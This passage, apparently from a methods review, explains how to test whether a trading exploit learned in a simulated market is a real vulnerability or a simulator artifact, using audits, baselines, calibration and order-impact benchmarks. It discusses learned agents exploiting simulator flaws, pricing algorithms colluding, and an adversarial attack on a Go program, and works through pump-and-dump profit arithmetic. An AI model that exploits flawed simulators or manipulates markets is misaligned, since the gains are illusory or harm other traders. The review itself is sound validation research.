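Apart from fees and dividends, gains and losses should add up to zero in any simulated market, as they did in Mizuta's. The audit adds up every participant's cash and shares before and after the exploit, valuing all remaining shares at one price. If the manipulator gains more than everyone else loses, the simulator is creating money. The audit should also separate cash from the value of unsold shares. Jefferies and Johnson point out in *Designing agent-based market models* that a trader has to complete a round trip, buying shares and selling them again or the reverse, to find out whether a profit is real.

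An audit is especially useful when a formula sets the price, because the simulator can then fill an order without finding anyone to take the other side. Some models have a market maker fill these orders. Farmer and Joshi's market maker fills every imbalance between buyers and sellers, and all their traders have "infinite credit". The market maker in *How to grow a bubble* (2008) has unlimited cash and shares.

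A market maker with unlimited funds can still make a profit. The one in *How to grow a bubble* does so on average because it moves the price before filling orders. But Jefferies and Johnson note that traders can profit by manipulating a market maker who adjusts the price to get rid of unwanted shares. No real dealer would keep losing money this way, so if most of an exploit's profit comes from an account that can't run out of money, the investigator has good reason to suspect an artifact.

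### The simplest rule that still works

A learned policy may contain thousands of numbers, and it is hard to see which ones matter. A rule with two or three numbers is easier to understand and to test elsewhere. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that buying at one constant speed and then selling at another is enough to make an expected profit in their model. Their market consists of a price formula and random noise, with no other traders to deceive, so the profit must come from the formula.

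Comparing a policy with a simple rule can also show how much of the policy's performance depends on the simulator. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) compares a neural network trained to make a four-legged robot walk with a rule that swings each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The rule has fewer than 25 adjustable numbers and ignores the robot's sensors. The network was faster in simulation, averaging 0.81 meters per second to the rule's 0.55, but slower on the real robot, at 0.04 to the rule's 0.36. The network had learned to send rapid, jerky commands, and the simulator did not model the motors that would have to carry them out.

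If the simple rule fails, the investigator may just have chosen a poor rule. Even if the rule works, the learned policy may earn its profit in a different way.

### Frozen and retrained strategies

After changing the simulator, the investigator can rerun the old strategy without further learning to see whether it is fragile. The investigator can also train a new strategy to see whether the weakness persists, perhaps in a form that needs different actions.

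Experiments with the board game Go show how much the two answers can differ. Researchers found an attack that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by making it misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from this attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. The extra training took only 8% as much computation as the defense.

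| Frozen strategy | Retrained strategy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The weakness does not depend on the removed assumption |
| Fails | Works | The old strategy depended on the assumption, but the weakness does not |
| Fails | Fails | The weakness depends on the assumption, or the search was too weak |
| Works | Fails | The search was too weak, since the old strategy shows that the exploit still exists |

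Retraining does not always show what a strategy depends on. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze pricing programs from 1,024 trained pairs and gave them new partners, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In an earlier experiment that they describe, Calvano and colleagues let the programs keep learning after the swap. The extra profit from collusion fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), however, reports that collusion between new partners did not recover with more training. It also reports that collusion survived a change of partner when the programs had a more restricted set of strategies, because they could no longer adapt so closely to one rival. Changing what the programs can learn may therefore affect collusion as much as changing the market.

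### A market with one institution and 20,000 traders

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, published an unusually full set of such tests. In their model, one institution trades a single stock with 20,000 small traders, most of whom tend to buy when the price has risen over the past five days. Each day, the institution decides how much to buy and how much to sell. It can do both at once, which is called wash trading. In the model, this pushes the price up without changing the institution's holdings. The price changes by

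ΔP/P = λ · sign(D) · √(|D|/V₀),

where D is net demand in shares, V₀ is the stock's base daily volume, and λ, which sets the strength of the impact, is 0.008. The price is also pulled gradually back toward the stock's underlying value.

An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 530 numbers in the institution's neural network to increase its return. Over 2,000 trading days, the trained institution completed 8 to 11 manipulation cycles. In a typical cycle, it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up with wash trades for 38 days, sold gradually over 130 days, and waited 28 days before starting again. Its mean return was 37.7% and its best was 51%. The 20 evaluation seeds all tested one trained network, so the results show that this network performs reliably, but not how often training would produce one like it.

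Zhou and colleagues then froze the network and removed parts of the market one at a time.

| Market | Mean return | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 36.7% | 9 |
| Wash trades do not move the price | 39.7% | 7.7 |
| No 10% limit on daily price changes | 37.6% | 8.7 |
| Traders herd at full strength while the institution sells | 37.1% | 8.8 |

The last row refers to a rule in the full model that halves the traders' herding while the institution is selling, to represent a seller who hides what it is doing. None of the three removals reduced the return.

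They also retrained the institution under other conditions. A smaller network with no memory of past days earned a mean return of 50%, compared with 40% for the original design after the same amount of training. A more serious doubt was that one version of the reward had included a bonus for completing cycles, which could have explained the cycles by itself. When retrained without the bonus, the institution still completed 6 to 11 cycles, and its realized profit rose from 43% to 51%. It also made money at five strengths of herding, with mean returns between 41% and 53%.

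Running the frozen network for 4,000 days instead of 2,000 raised its return only from 39.0% to 43.2%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the small traders' shrinking capacity to trade. But the network had trained on 2,000-day runs and one of its inputs counts the days, so it may never have learned how to trade after day 2,000. Retraining it on longer runs would help separate these explanations. The number of cycles in the longer run is unclear, because it is 10 in the table and 16 to 20 in the text.

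Zhou and colleagues tested the impact formula in a simplified version of the market. It has one equation for the price and one for the institution's holdings, and a smooth trading rule replaces the neural network. With square-root impact, lasting cycles appeared once the institution's capital exceeded about 1.3% of the value of all tradable shares. The cycles disappeared when impact was proportional to demand (linear impact).

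### What the cycles depend on

The criticisms below are inferences from the published numbers, not claims made by Zhou and colleagues. The tests in the full simulation varied secondary rules but not the impact formula, which the claim in the paper's title depends on.

Two of the removals could hardly have made a difference. In the reduced equations, the institution's buying raises the price by about 0.35% a day, so a 10% daily limit would seldom apply. In the same equations, the institution orders about 3.2 million shares a day, roughly 140 times the herding traders' maximum net demand of 23,000. If the full simulation has similar proportions, doubling the traders' herding during sales would barely affect the price.

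The same ratio makes it unclear who takes the other side of the institution's trades. The herding traders' net orders could match less than 1% of them, and even the random part of daily demand is only about 190,000 shares. Since a formula moves the price, the simulation can fill the rest without a willing buyer or seller. The institution starts with 750 million yuan, so a 37.7% return is a gain of about 283 million. If all of that came from the 20,000 small traders, they would lose an average of 14,000 yuan each, while the median trader starts with about 30,000 in cash. Zhou and colleagues don't report these losses or the account of any other counterparty. Without those figures, most of the profit could be coming from a counterparty that the simulation merely assumes in order to fill the institution's orders.

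Zhou and colleagues first conclude from the removal table that the feedback between herding and price impact drives the cycles. But when they remove herding entirely from the reduced equations, the price still cycles, with an amplitude of 2.17% instead of 2.27%. That amplitude measures the price swing, so it does not show that the institution would make a profit without herding. When they retrained the institution in the full market, the weakest herding they used was a third of the normal strength. Retraining it there with no herding would be an obvious next test.

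The switch to linear impact changed more than the shape of the formula. Zhou and colleagues kept the same λ, which makes linear impact much weaker for small orders. For example, an order equal to 1% of base daily volume moves the price by 0.08% under the square-root formula but only 0.008% under the linear one. Their own condition for cycles to begin shows why this matters. With herding removed, it is

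κ · Q · g_x > μ + Q · g_q / N.

Here κ is how steeply the price responds to small orders, Q is the institution's order capacity, and N is the number of tradable shares. The institution buys more as the price rises (g_x) and less as its holdings grow (g_q), while μ is the pull of the price back to underlying value. The impact formula affects the condition only through κ. A linear formula with a large enough coefficient would have the same κ and satisfy the same condition, though that wouldn't guarantee stable cycles. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the formula's shape from the effect of its strength.

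An institution might also still profit if the cycles stopped. In the full simulation, an institution with only 1% of the value of tradable shares, below the threshold for lasting cycles, still found a strategy that returned 168%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is for lasting cycles, not profitability.

The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of linear impact when the small traders are alone in the market. The abstract describes that market as unconditionally stable, but the main text describes it as unstable at moderate levels of herding. Someone would need to rerun the full simulation at several strengths of linear impact to find out which is right.

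Zhou and colleagues don't report testing the most promising simple rule in the full market, which is to buy until the institution's holdings reach one level and sell once they pass another. Their theory suggests that this is the best strategy. The three simple rules they tried respond to the past five days' return. All three lost money, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that such rules lack the memory to coordinate a cycle. But the smaller network has no memory either, and it did better than the original. Unlike the three rules, it can observe the institution's holdings. If the holdings rule worked, it would be much easier to trace the profit to its source.

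### Assumptions nobody thought to vary

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes core assumptions, which modelers consider important, from accessory assumptions, which they add only to make the model run. It defines an artifact as a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeler wrongly believes is unimportant. A removal test can expose an artifact only if someone thinks to vary that assumption, and modelers may not know they have made it. For example, ordinary computer arithmetic makes 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 slightly less than zero, which could trigger a rule meant for negative numbers.

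Running more variants doesn't help if they all share the faulty assumption. Critics object that the models in such comparisons are rarely independent. This objection applies directly to Zhou and colleagues' full simulation, where every variant used the same square-root formula. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) replies to these critics. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) says the value of these comparisons as evidence is contested, but argues that learning that a result is not robust can also be useful.

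Nowak and May's well-known model of cooperation contained an assumption of this kind. They simulated players on a grid who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbors, all updating their choices at the same moment, and found that cooperation could last. *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* repeated the experiment with players updating one at a time, as they would in a world without a shared clock, and the lasting cooperation disappeared. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), some later studies found the original conclusions robust, while others found that the effect of update timing occurred only in particular versions of the game or when players had short memories. Zhou and colleagues' market also runs on a shared clock, with the institution and all 20,000 traders acting once a day, and none of their tests changed that.

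## Comparing the simulated market with real price statistics

Researchers need outside evidence to find faults that all the variants share. They usually run the simulated market and compare its prices with real ones. The two price histories won't match day by day because both depend on chance, so researchers compare stylized facts, which are statistical regularities found across many markets and periods. Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, call this the most common way to validate an agent-based model. It is also cheap, and Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets*, relied on stylized facts because detailed order data from every US stock exchange would have cost too much.

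### Stylized facts and how to measure them

*Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) gives the standard list of 11 statistical facts about markets. Most concern returns (percentage price changes over a fixed period) and volatility (how large those changes tend to be). Tests of agent-based models concentrate on three of the facts.

Extreme returns are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution, where a daily move of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years of trading. Kurtosis measures extremes by averaging the fourth power of each return's distance from the mean and dividing by the square of the variance, so a few huge returns raise it sharply. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found a kurtosis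 of 21.5 for five-minute changes in the exchange rate between the Deutsche mark and the dollar. Another measure, the tail index, describes how quickly large returns become rarer with size, and the Hill estimator estimates it from only the largest returns. Cont's list of stylized facts puts the index between 2 and 5 for most data. At an index of 3, returns above a given large size are eight times as common as returns above twice that size.

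In real markets, past returns barely help predict the direction of later ones. Researchers test this by calculating the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between returns a fixed time apart. It is close to zero except over intervals shorter than about 20 minutes.

Large price moves tend to follow other large moves, whether up or down, a pattern called volatility clustering. To measure it, the researcher drops the sign from each return or squares it, then calculates the autocorrelation as before. For five-minute returns on S&P 500 futures, the autocorrelation of these sizes started above 0.1 and stayed positive for at least 100 intervals, or more than eight hours of trading.

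The other eight facts on the list are:

- Large falls are more common than equally large rises.
- Returns look more like a normal distribution when measured over longer periods.
- Volatility comes in irregular bursts at every time scale.
- Extreme returns remain unusually common after correcting for clustering.
- The autocorrelation of the sizes of returns fades slowly, falling by roughly half when the time gap grows tenfold.
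- Volatility tends to be higher when prices have fallen.
- Trading volume and volatility rise and fall together.
- Volatility over long periods predicts volatility over short periods better than the reverse.

Real stocks don't necessarily show all 11 facts. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues checked for them in the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019. They found clear evidence for eight and none for the other three. They also mention a simulated market that reproduces ten, so a model can show more of the facts than the real stocks it is meant to resemble.

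The unit of time also affects the comparison. Returns approach a normal distribution sooner when researchers count time in trades instead of minutes, because this evens out busy and quiet periods. Simulators often count time in events, as Mizuta's does, so comparing them with minute-by-minute prices may show a difference that comes only from the unit of time.

### Realism metrics for order books

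Price statistics leave out most of what happens in a limit order book. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) gives a longer list of metrics for simulators that model the book. It covers the sizes and prices of new orders, the time between orders, how long orders wait before they trade or are cancelled, and how trading volume varies during the day. It also includes correlations between assets and the relationship between price changes and the imbalance of buying and selling.

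They applied some of these metrics to two simulated markets. One contained 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, who place orders at random times based on a noisy estimate of the stock's value and ignore the order book. The other had 50 of these traders, 24 momentum traders who follow price trends, 25 traders who estimate which prices are likely to be accepted, and one market maker. The real data came from random samples of 50 US stocks for each trading day of 2011 and from JPMorgan's order book in June 2019.

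| Statistic | Result in the simulated markets |
|---|---|
| Extreme returns | Present in both, and closer to real data in the mixed market |
| Autocorrelation of 30-minute returns | Both failed to reproduce the concentration around zero |
| Volatility clustering | Faded over time in both, as in real data |
| Volume and volatility | Neither reproduced the real distribution of correlations |
| Volume during the day | The mixed market was quiet at the open and close, when real markets are busiest |

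The random traders produced extreme returns without any trend followers, so an investigator studying a pump and dump can't infer from extreme returns that a market contains the trend followers the scheme depends on.

### Fitting the model's parameters

A stricter approach is calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its output resembles a particular set of real data. In the method of simulated moments, the researcher chooses several statistics, calculates them from real prices, and searches for the parameter values θ that minimize

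f(θ) = GᵀWG.

Here G contains the differences between the simulated and real statistics, averaged over several runs. The matrix W gives more weight to statistics that the real data determine precisely and accounts for correlations between the statistics.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the parameters are right. Suppose a simulated market contains trend followers who all place the same order. Ten traders buying 100 shares each have the same total demand as 100 traders buying 10 shares each, so any statistic that depends only on the total will be the same in both cases. More complicated models can have many such equivalent combinations, which are harder to spot.

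*The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) reports this problem in a model by Jacob Leal and colleagues. The model's slow traders switch between following trends and trading toward the stock's underlying value, while its fast traders become active after large price moves. The model passed the usual test by producing extreme returns, almost no autocorrelation of returns, and clustered volatility.

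Platt and Gebbie then varied ten parameters to fit one-minute prices of the mining company Anglo American on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in November 2013. They used five statistics of the logarithm of the price: its mean, standard deviation and kurtosis, a comparison of its whole distribution with the real one, and the Hurst exponent, which describes how price fluctuations grow over longer periods. They repeated the search 20 times with one optimization method and 10 times with another.

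Only one parameter converged to a consistent value. It sets the average upward drift in the slow traders' order prices and in the stock's underlying value. Two others, which control the randomness of those quantities, visibly affected the fit but did not converge. The remaining seven, including the numbers of slow and fast traders and how strongly trend followers react to price changes, had mostly small and erratic effects. Even the worst combinations of these seven typically raised f to no more than 5,000, while a bad choice of drift raised it above 20 million.

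The best result from each search method shows how much freedom this leaves.

| Parameter | Best fit, first method | Best fit, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Trend followers' reaction to price changes | 0.0433 | 0.0025 |
| Value traders' reaction to mispricing | 0.0068 | 0.0222 |
| Number of slow traders | 9,783 | 9,668 |
| Number of fast traders | 5,150 | 5,949 |

Both parameter sets matched the mean and standard deviation of the real data but overestimated the kurtosis. The second set matched the Hurst exponent better. Yet the trend followers react 17 times as strongly in the first set as in the second. Other parameters differ too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trend following. Still, a pump and dump could easily be profitable under one set and not the other.

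Jacob Leal and colleagues had varied the number of fast traders in this model to study their effect on flash crashes, which are sudden, brief collapses in price. Platt and Gebbie question such conclusions because the number of fast traders has so little systematic effect on the model's fit to real prices. Varying a parameter shows what happens in the model, but if real prices don't determine that parameter, it's unclear what the corresponding change in a real market would be.

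Platt and Gebbie repeated the exercise with a different model, by Preis and colleagues, in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016). The model has 250 traders who place waiting orders and 250 who trade immediately. Waiting orders depend on the current state of the book, whereas Jacob Leal's slow traders ignore it. Platt and Gebbie varied six parameters, and the two that control how far from the best price traders place their orders had a clear effect. When they fitted only these two, eight searches gave almost the same answer. The other four were the rates at which traders place waiting orders, cancel them and trade immediately, and the speed at which the balance between buying and selling changes. Very bad values of these spoiled the fit, but a wide range of other values fitted about equally well.

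Platt and Gebbie conclude that reproducing stylized facts, the statistical patterns common to real prices, is not enough to validate intraday models that match individual orders. Both models they examined reproduced these patterns with very different values for most of their behavioral parameters. Platt and Gebbie suggest that order matching causes the problem because it preserves the effects of order prices but blurs the effects of other behavior.

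The evidence for that explanation is limited. Both experiments used the same week of prices for one stock, and calculating W involved a matrix that was almost impossible to invert reliably. None of the five statistics directly measured volatility clustering, so a richer set might have determined more parameters. Platt and Gebbie did rule out the simple explanation that they had more parameters than statistics. When they fitted only four parameters of the first model, the drift was again much easier to determine than the numbers of traders.

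In real markets, buy orders tend to follow buy orders for long periods, partly because traders split large orders. The second model lacked this pattern with its original settings but showed it after calibration, even though calibration had not targeted it.

An investigator can keep many parameter settings that fit well, instead of only the best one, and run the exploit in all of them. Uncertainty about the parameters matters less if the exploit makes money in every setting. If it makes money in only some, the investigator knows which parameter needs better evidence.

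### Two markets with the same statistics

Even if the simulated market matches real price statistics perfectly, it may still respond unrealistically to the exploiting agent, because the statistics usually describe the market without that agent. The walking-robot recordings have a similar gap because they contain no falls.

Ordinary traders behave identically in two invented markets, A and B. In both, every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by $1, and every 10,000 sold lower it by $1. The only difference is that market B has a group of followers who buy 40,000 shares the day after any single trader buys more than 20,000 in a day. No ordinary trader buys that much, so with the same random numbers the two markets produce identical prices, and every statistic computed from them is the same at every time scale.

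Now a manipulator buys 50,000 shares and sells them after the followers have had time to act. The table ignores fees and random price changes.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $100 | $100 |
| Price after the manipulator buys | $105 | $105 |
| Price after any followers buy | $105 | $109 |
| Price after the manipulator sells | $100 | $104 |
| Average purchase price | $102.50 | $102.50 |
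| Average sale price | $102.50 | $106.50 |
| Manipulator's profit | $0 | $200,000 |

Real price histories include periods when a large buyer was active, so they hold some information about how other traders react. But one such period would barely change a statistic calculated over a year of trading.

Including the learning agent in the comparison isn't necessarily enough, because familiar price statistics can be insensitive to a new participant. Dicks and Gebbie added an agent to their simulated market that learned to execute a large order cheaply, not to manipulate anyone. Most of the price statistics barely changed, although the Hurst exponent fell because the agent split its order into pieces.

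Some realism checks test the simulator's input data rather than the simulated behavior. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) applies Vyetrenko and colleagues' metrics to a simulator that takes recorded order-book data as input. It acknowledges that, with a single learning agent, evaluating the simulator's realism is equivalent to evaluating the realism of that input.

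### Why the comparison is still useful

Comparing a model with stylized facts can quickly expose a bad one, and the data are easy to get. Cont observed in 2001 that most models of the time failed to reproduce all the facts at once, and the simulated markets that Vyetrenko and colleagues tested failed several basic comparisons. Dicks and Gebbie accept much of Platt and Gebbie's criticism but still consider the comparison a good test when researchers also calibrate the model and analyze how sensitive the results are to each parameter.

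Matching many facts over several time scales is harder than matching one. A modeler can get the right kurtosis for one-minute returns by adding occasional large shocks, but those shocks must also produce the right kurtosis for hourly and daily returns and arrive in realistic clusters. Each added requirement rules out some models. A fact is also more informative when rival explanations for a market's behavior predict different values for it.

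However, several explanations often predict the same values. *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (Beikirch, Cramer and colleagues, 2019) reproduced extreme returns and clustered volatility in two quite different models. In one, clustering appeared when the size of random price shocks depended on the imbalance between buyers and sellers. In the other, traders switched between following trends and trading on underlying value. Seven versions of the switching model all produced extreme returns, and none was clearly the most realistic.

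Beikirch and colleagues also found that a stylized fact can depend on an arbitrary choice. In a third model, increasing the number of traders from 99 to 999 greatly changed how often extreme returns occurred. An investigator should therefore repeat the comparison with more traders before treating a match as evidence for the model.

### Newer benchmarks

Researchers often test for stylized facts only by looking at a graph for the expected pattern. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) replaces this visual judgment with numerical scores for models that generate order-book data. It compares the real and simulated distributions of quantities such as order volumes, the time before cancellation, and the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

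One score adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions and divides by two, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. If the real spread is one cent 60% of the time and two cents 40% of the time, while the simulated spread is split evenly between the two, the score is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Another score also depends on how far apart the values are, so replacing a one-cent spread with a ten-cent one raises it more than replacing it with a two-cent one.

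The benchmark also compares distributions under particular conditions, which matters because exploits often create unusual conditions. Nagy and colleagues' best model was a neural network that generates orders one at a time, much as a language model generates text. For Alphabet's stock, it did not fully reproduce how spreads widen when volatility is high. An average over all conditions would partly hide this error, since volatile periods are a small share of the data.

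Errors also grew the longer the models ran. Each model starts from real data and then continues from its own output, so early mistakes affect everything that follows. A strategy that takes a long time to pay off may therefore earn its profit after the simulation has become unrealistic.

As the hardest test, Nagy and colleagues trained a second neural network to tell real order books from simulated ones. It scored 0.83 on the best model's Alphabet data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It almost always recognized the output of an older model based on random order arrivals. The older model matched the distances of orders from the current price fairly well, but it did not reproduce how real prices respond to orders, which has to be tested separately.

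LOB-Bench has not replaced the traditional comparison with stylized facts. Ishbulatov (2026), in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, calls them the central validation target for agent-based models. Ishbulatov also proposes checking the order book and individual traders, comparing the simulation with historical crises, and comparing it directly with zero-intelligence traders. The last comparison would show whether more elaborate traders make the market more realistic, but Ishbulatov has not yet built the simulator.

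### What a pass or a fail says about an exploit

When a comparison reveals an error in the simulator, the investigator has to ask whether the exploit depends on it. If simulated returns were strongly autocorrelated over 30 minutes, for example, a trader could predict prices and profit without manipulating anyone. That error would cast serious doubt on a pump and dump that relies on a continuing rise. An unrealistic pattern of trading volume at the market's open and close would matter much less if the strategy worked at any time of day. Neither error would prove that the exploit is an artifact, because an unrealistic simulator can still contain a weakness that real markets share.

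If the simulator passes, the investigator can say that the exploit works in a market whose ordinary prices look realistic. The less likely a simulator without the weakness would have been to pass, the more strongly this result suggests that the exploit is a real vulnerability. Markets A and B both pass every test of ordinary prices, so passing provides no such evidence in their case. An investigator can tell them apart only by placing a large order and watching what the other traders do.

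## Testing how the simulated market reacts to the agent's orders

A pump and dump pays only if other traders respond to the manipulator's purchases in a particular way. An investigator can check the simulated response with an intervention test, which inserts orders into the simulator and compares its reaction with measurements from real markets.

### Historical replay

Historical replay feeds a simulated exchange the recorded orders of a past day in their original sequence. With no agent present, this reproduces that day's prices, and therefore their statistics, exactly. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) call this realism in isolation and distinguish it from interactive realism, a believable response to an outside trader. Replay lacks interactive realism because the recorded orders stay the same whatever the agent does.

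If the replay runs through a working order book, an agent can still move the price, because its purchases use up the cheapest sell orders. Coletta and colleagues bought steadily for five minutes, accounting for about 70% of all trading. The price rose further in replay than in a simulator that reacts, because fewer new sell orders replaced those they had used up. It dropped back when they stopped and the recorded sell orders kept arriving at their old prices. A large buy order that waited in the book had almost no effect.

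Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) warned in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* that a program trained on replayed market data may learn to exploit conditions that would vanish if the market responded. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026) give an example in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*. Their agents had to sell 20 units of bitcoin within 50 minutes, against recorded order books that their sales did not change. The order was about as large as all the visible demand (a median of 20.9 units). Yet selling everything at once cost only 0.21 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 0.39 for selling in equal steps. A rule that penalized late sales explains part of the difference. After a change to the training, one type of agent reduced its average cost to 0.01 basis points, which Ardaiz and colleagues say was possible only because the replay is frictionless.

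Replay is still useful as a negative control. If a test detects a reaction from the recorded traders, the test must be faulty, because they cannot react.

### Matched runs with and without the orders

The basic intervention test is to run the simulation with and without the program's orders, as Mizuta did, and to repeat the comparison many times. The average difference in price is the orders' impact. Nobody can run this test in a real market, where only one of the two cases happens.

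In *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*, Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022) used the test on a neural network that generates orders. Their agent traded for half an hour at between 10% and 50% of the usual volume. At 10%, the price rose by as much as 0.5% and then returned to its normal level. At 50%, it rose by more than 1% and stayed above its normal level. They judged this consistent with real markets, but they compared only the general pattern, so a reaction several times too strong could have passed the test.

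### The LOB-Impact Benchmark

In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the intervention test into a standard procedure with numerical pass marks. They applied it to five neural networks that generate order-book messages, such as new orders, cancellations and trades, one at a time. The test covered five Nasdaq stocks in January 2026, a month they had kept out of the training data. For each stock, they ran every phase 1,024 times in each direction, across 20 trading days.

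The procedure begins with free generation, in which the network runs without any inserted orders. The benchmark checks whether buy orders tend to follow buy orders while price changes stay nearly unpredictable, as in real markets. It also checks how far the price drifts by itself.

Next, the benchmark inserts a metaorder, a large order split into many small ones. It consists of 100 orders that trade immediately, each of the stock's median trade size. They are spaced so that they make up 10% of all orders that trade immediately. For the chipmaker AMD, each order is for about 20 shares, with about 400 generated messages between consecutive orders, or about 40,000 in all.

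The test runs once with buying and once with selling, and the impact is half the difference between the two price changes. Suppose the price drifts up 3 cents by itself and the orders move it 5 cents in the direction of the trade. The buying run ends 8 cents up and the selling run ends 2 cents down, so the drift cancels out and half the difference is 5 cents.

The benchmark tests whether the impact fades by inserting a shorter metaorder of 10 orders, then letting the network run for ten times as long without inserting any more. Studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues cite found that the impact of real metaorders falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the length of the execution, and to about half by ten times that length.

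A purchase can raise the price in two ways. It uses up sell orders, which happens in any order book, even in replay, and it may lead other traders who see it to change what they do. To separate the two effects, Nigmatulin and colleagues repeated the 100-order test as a blind run. The inserted orders still fill in the simulated book, but the network's input excludes both the orders and their effect on the book, so it continues as if nothing had happened. Any price change in the blind run comes from the mechanics of the book, and the extra change in the normal run comes from the network's learned reaction.

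The blind run is necessary because the shape of the impact does not reveal its cause. Nigmatulin and colleagues also tested replays with simple impact rules added and no learned traders. On AMD, impact in these replays grew with order size in much the same way as in the neural networks.

All five networks received the same verdicts on all five stocks.

| Question | Unaltered replay | Neural networks |
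|---|---|---|
| Does free generation match the real balance of order flow and price changes? | Yes | No |
| Do inserted orders move the price in a regular way? | No | Yes |
| Is the impact mostly a learned reaction? | Not applicable | Yes |
| Does it follow the square-root law? | Not applicable | No |
| Does it fade after the last order? | Not applicable | No |

The second row means that the impact I fits a formula I = a·q^δ, where q is the quantity traded so far as a fraction of daily volume. This held for all 25 combinations of network and stock, although nobody had trained the networks to produce impact. In the blind runs, the price moved at most a third as far as in the normal runs, and in 16 of the 25 cases less than a tenth as far.

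Under the square-root law, an empirical finding about real metaorders, δ is about 0.5, so doubling an order raises its impact by 41%. The networks' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so doubling an order raised its impact by 55% to 131%. Every 95% confidence interval excluded 0.5.

The impact was also much too large. Buying about 2,000 shares of AMD in 100 small orders moved the simulated price by 17 to 70 basis points, which is 4 to 17 times the impact expected from real metaorders. The excess was generally greater for Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks not in the training data.

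After the last order, AMD's price kept moving in the same direction in four of the five networks' simulations. In the fifth, it fell to 88% of the peak, but that network's price also drifted heavily without any orders, so Nigmatulin and colleagues did not count this as fading impact. They dismissed the largest falls on other stocks for the same reason. The pass mark was not especially strict, because the price only had to fall to 81% of the peak on AMD, as it did in a replay with fading impact written into it, rather than to the two-thirds seen in real markets.

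Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the networks' memory is too short. In a real market, new sell orders replace those that a buyer has used up, so each purchase's effect on the price partly fades before the next purchase. If the effects of 100 equal purchases never faded, they would add up to 100 times the effect of one, whereas the square-root law implies only 10 times. To bring the price back down, a network may need a record of the price before the metaorder began. The networks had 500 or 4,000 messages of context, far fewer than the 40,000 in an AMD metaorder. The longer context did not fix the problem, but it was still too short to test the explanation properly.

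Markets A and B illustrated that a simulated market can match ordinary statistics without reacting correctly, and the benchmark also gives real examples of this. The models that best imitated ordinary order flow tended to have more realistic impact exponents on Alphabet's stock but less realistic ones on Microsoft's.

These results cover one trading pace, one order size and one month. All the inserted orders traded immediately, so the benchmark doesn't show how the networks would react to spoofing, which relies on orders that haven't yet traded.

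### How a wrong reaction creates an exploit

Nigmatulin and colleagues warn that a simulator like this "can reward schedules that a real book would punish." They were writing about programs that execute large orders, and they did not train one. The same fault could reward a trader who pushes the price up and sells later, but this is an inference from their measurements, not one of their findings.

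Lasting impact alone is not enough. In market A, the price stayed up after the manipulator's purchases, but the manipulator's own sales pushed it back down and the profit was zero. A rough calculation shows what else matters. If buying raises the price by I in total and follows the formula above, the average purchase price is I/(1 + δ) above the starting price. Let f be the fraction of I that remains when the selling begins. If selling pushes the price down in the same way as buying pushed it up, then

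profit per share = I · (f − 2/(1 + δ)).

In market A, f and δ both equal 1, so the formula gives zero. The table applies the formula to the AMD results. S5, Mamba3 and GDN are network designs, and "4k" marks the versions that read 4,000 messages.

| Market | Exponent δ | Impact left, f | Profit as a share of peak impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 | −83% to −67% |
| S5 | 0.66 | 1.19 | −1% |
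| S5-4k | 0.79 | 1.15 | 3% |
| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 9% |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 1.36 | 32% |
| GDN | 0.90 | 0.88 | −17% |

The calculation ignores the spread and combines an exponent from the 100-order test with a value of f from the 10-order test, so the small profits in the table could easily disappear. But a scheme that loses heavily under realistic impact comes close to breaking even in most of these simulators, and an optimizer would search for variations that do better.

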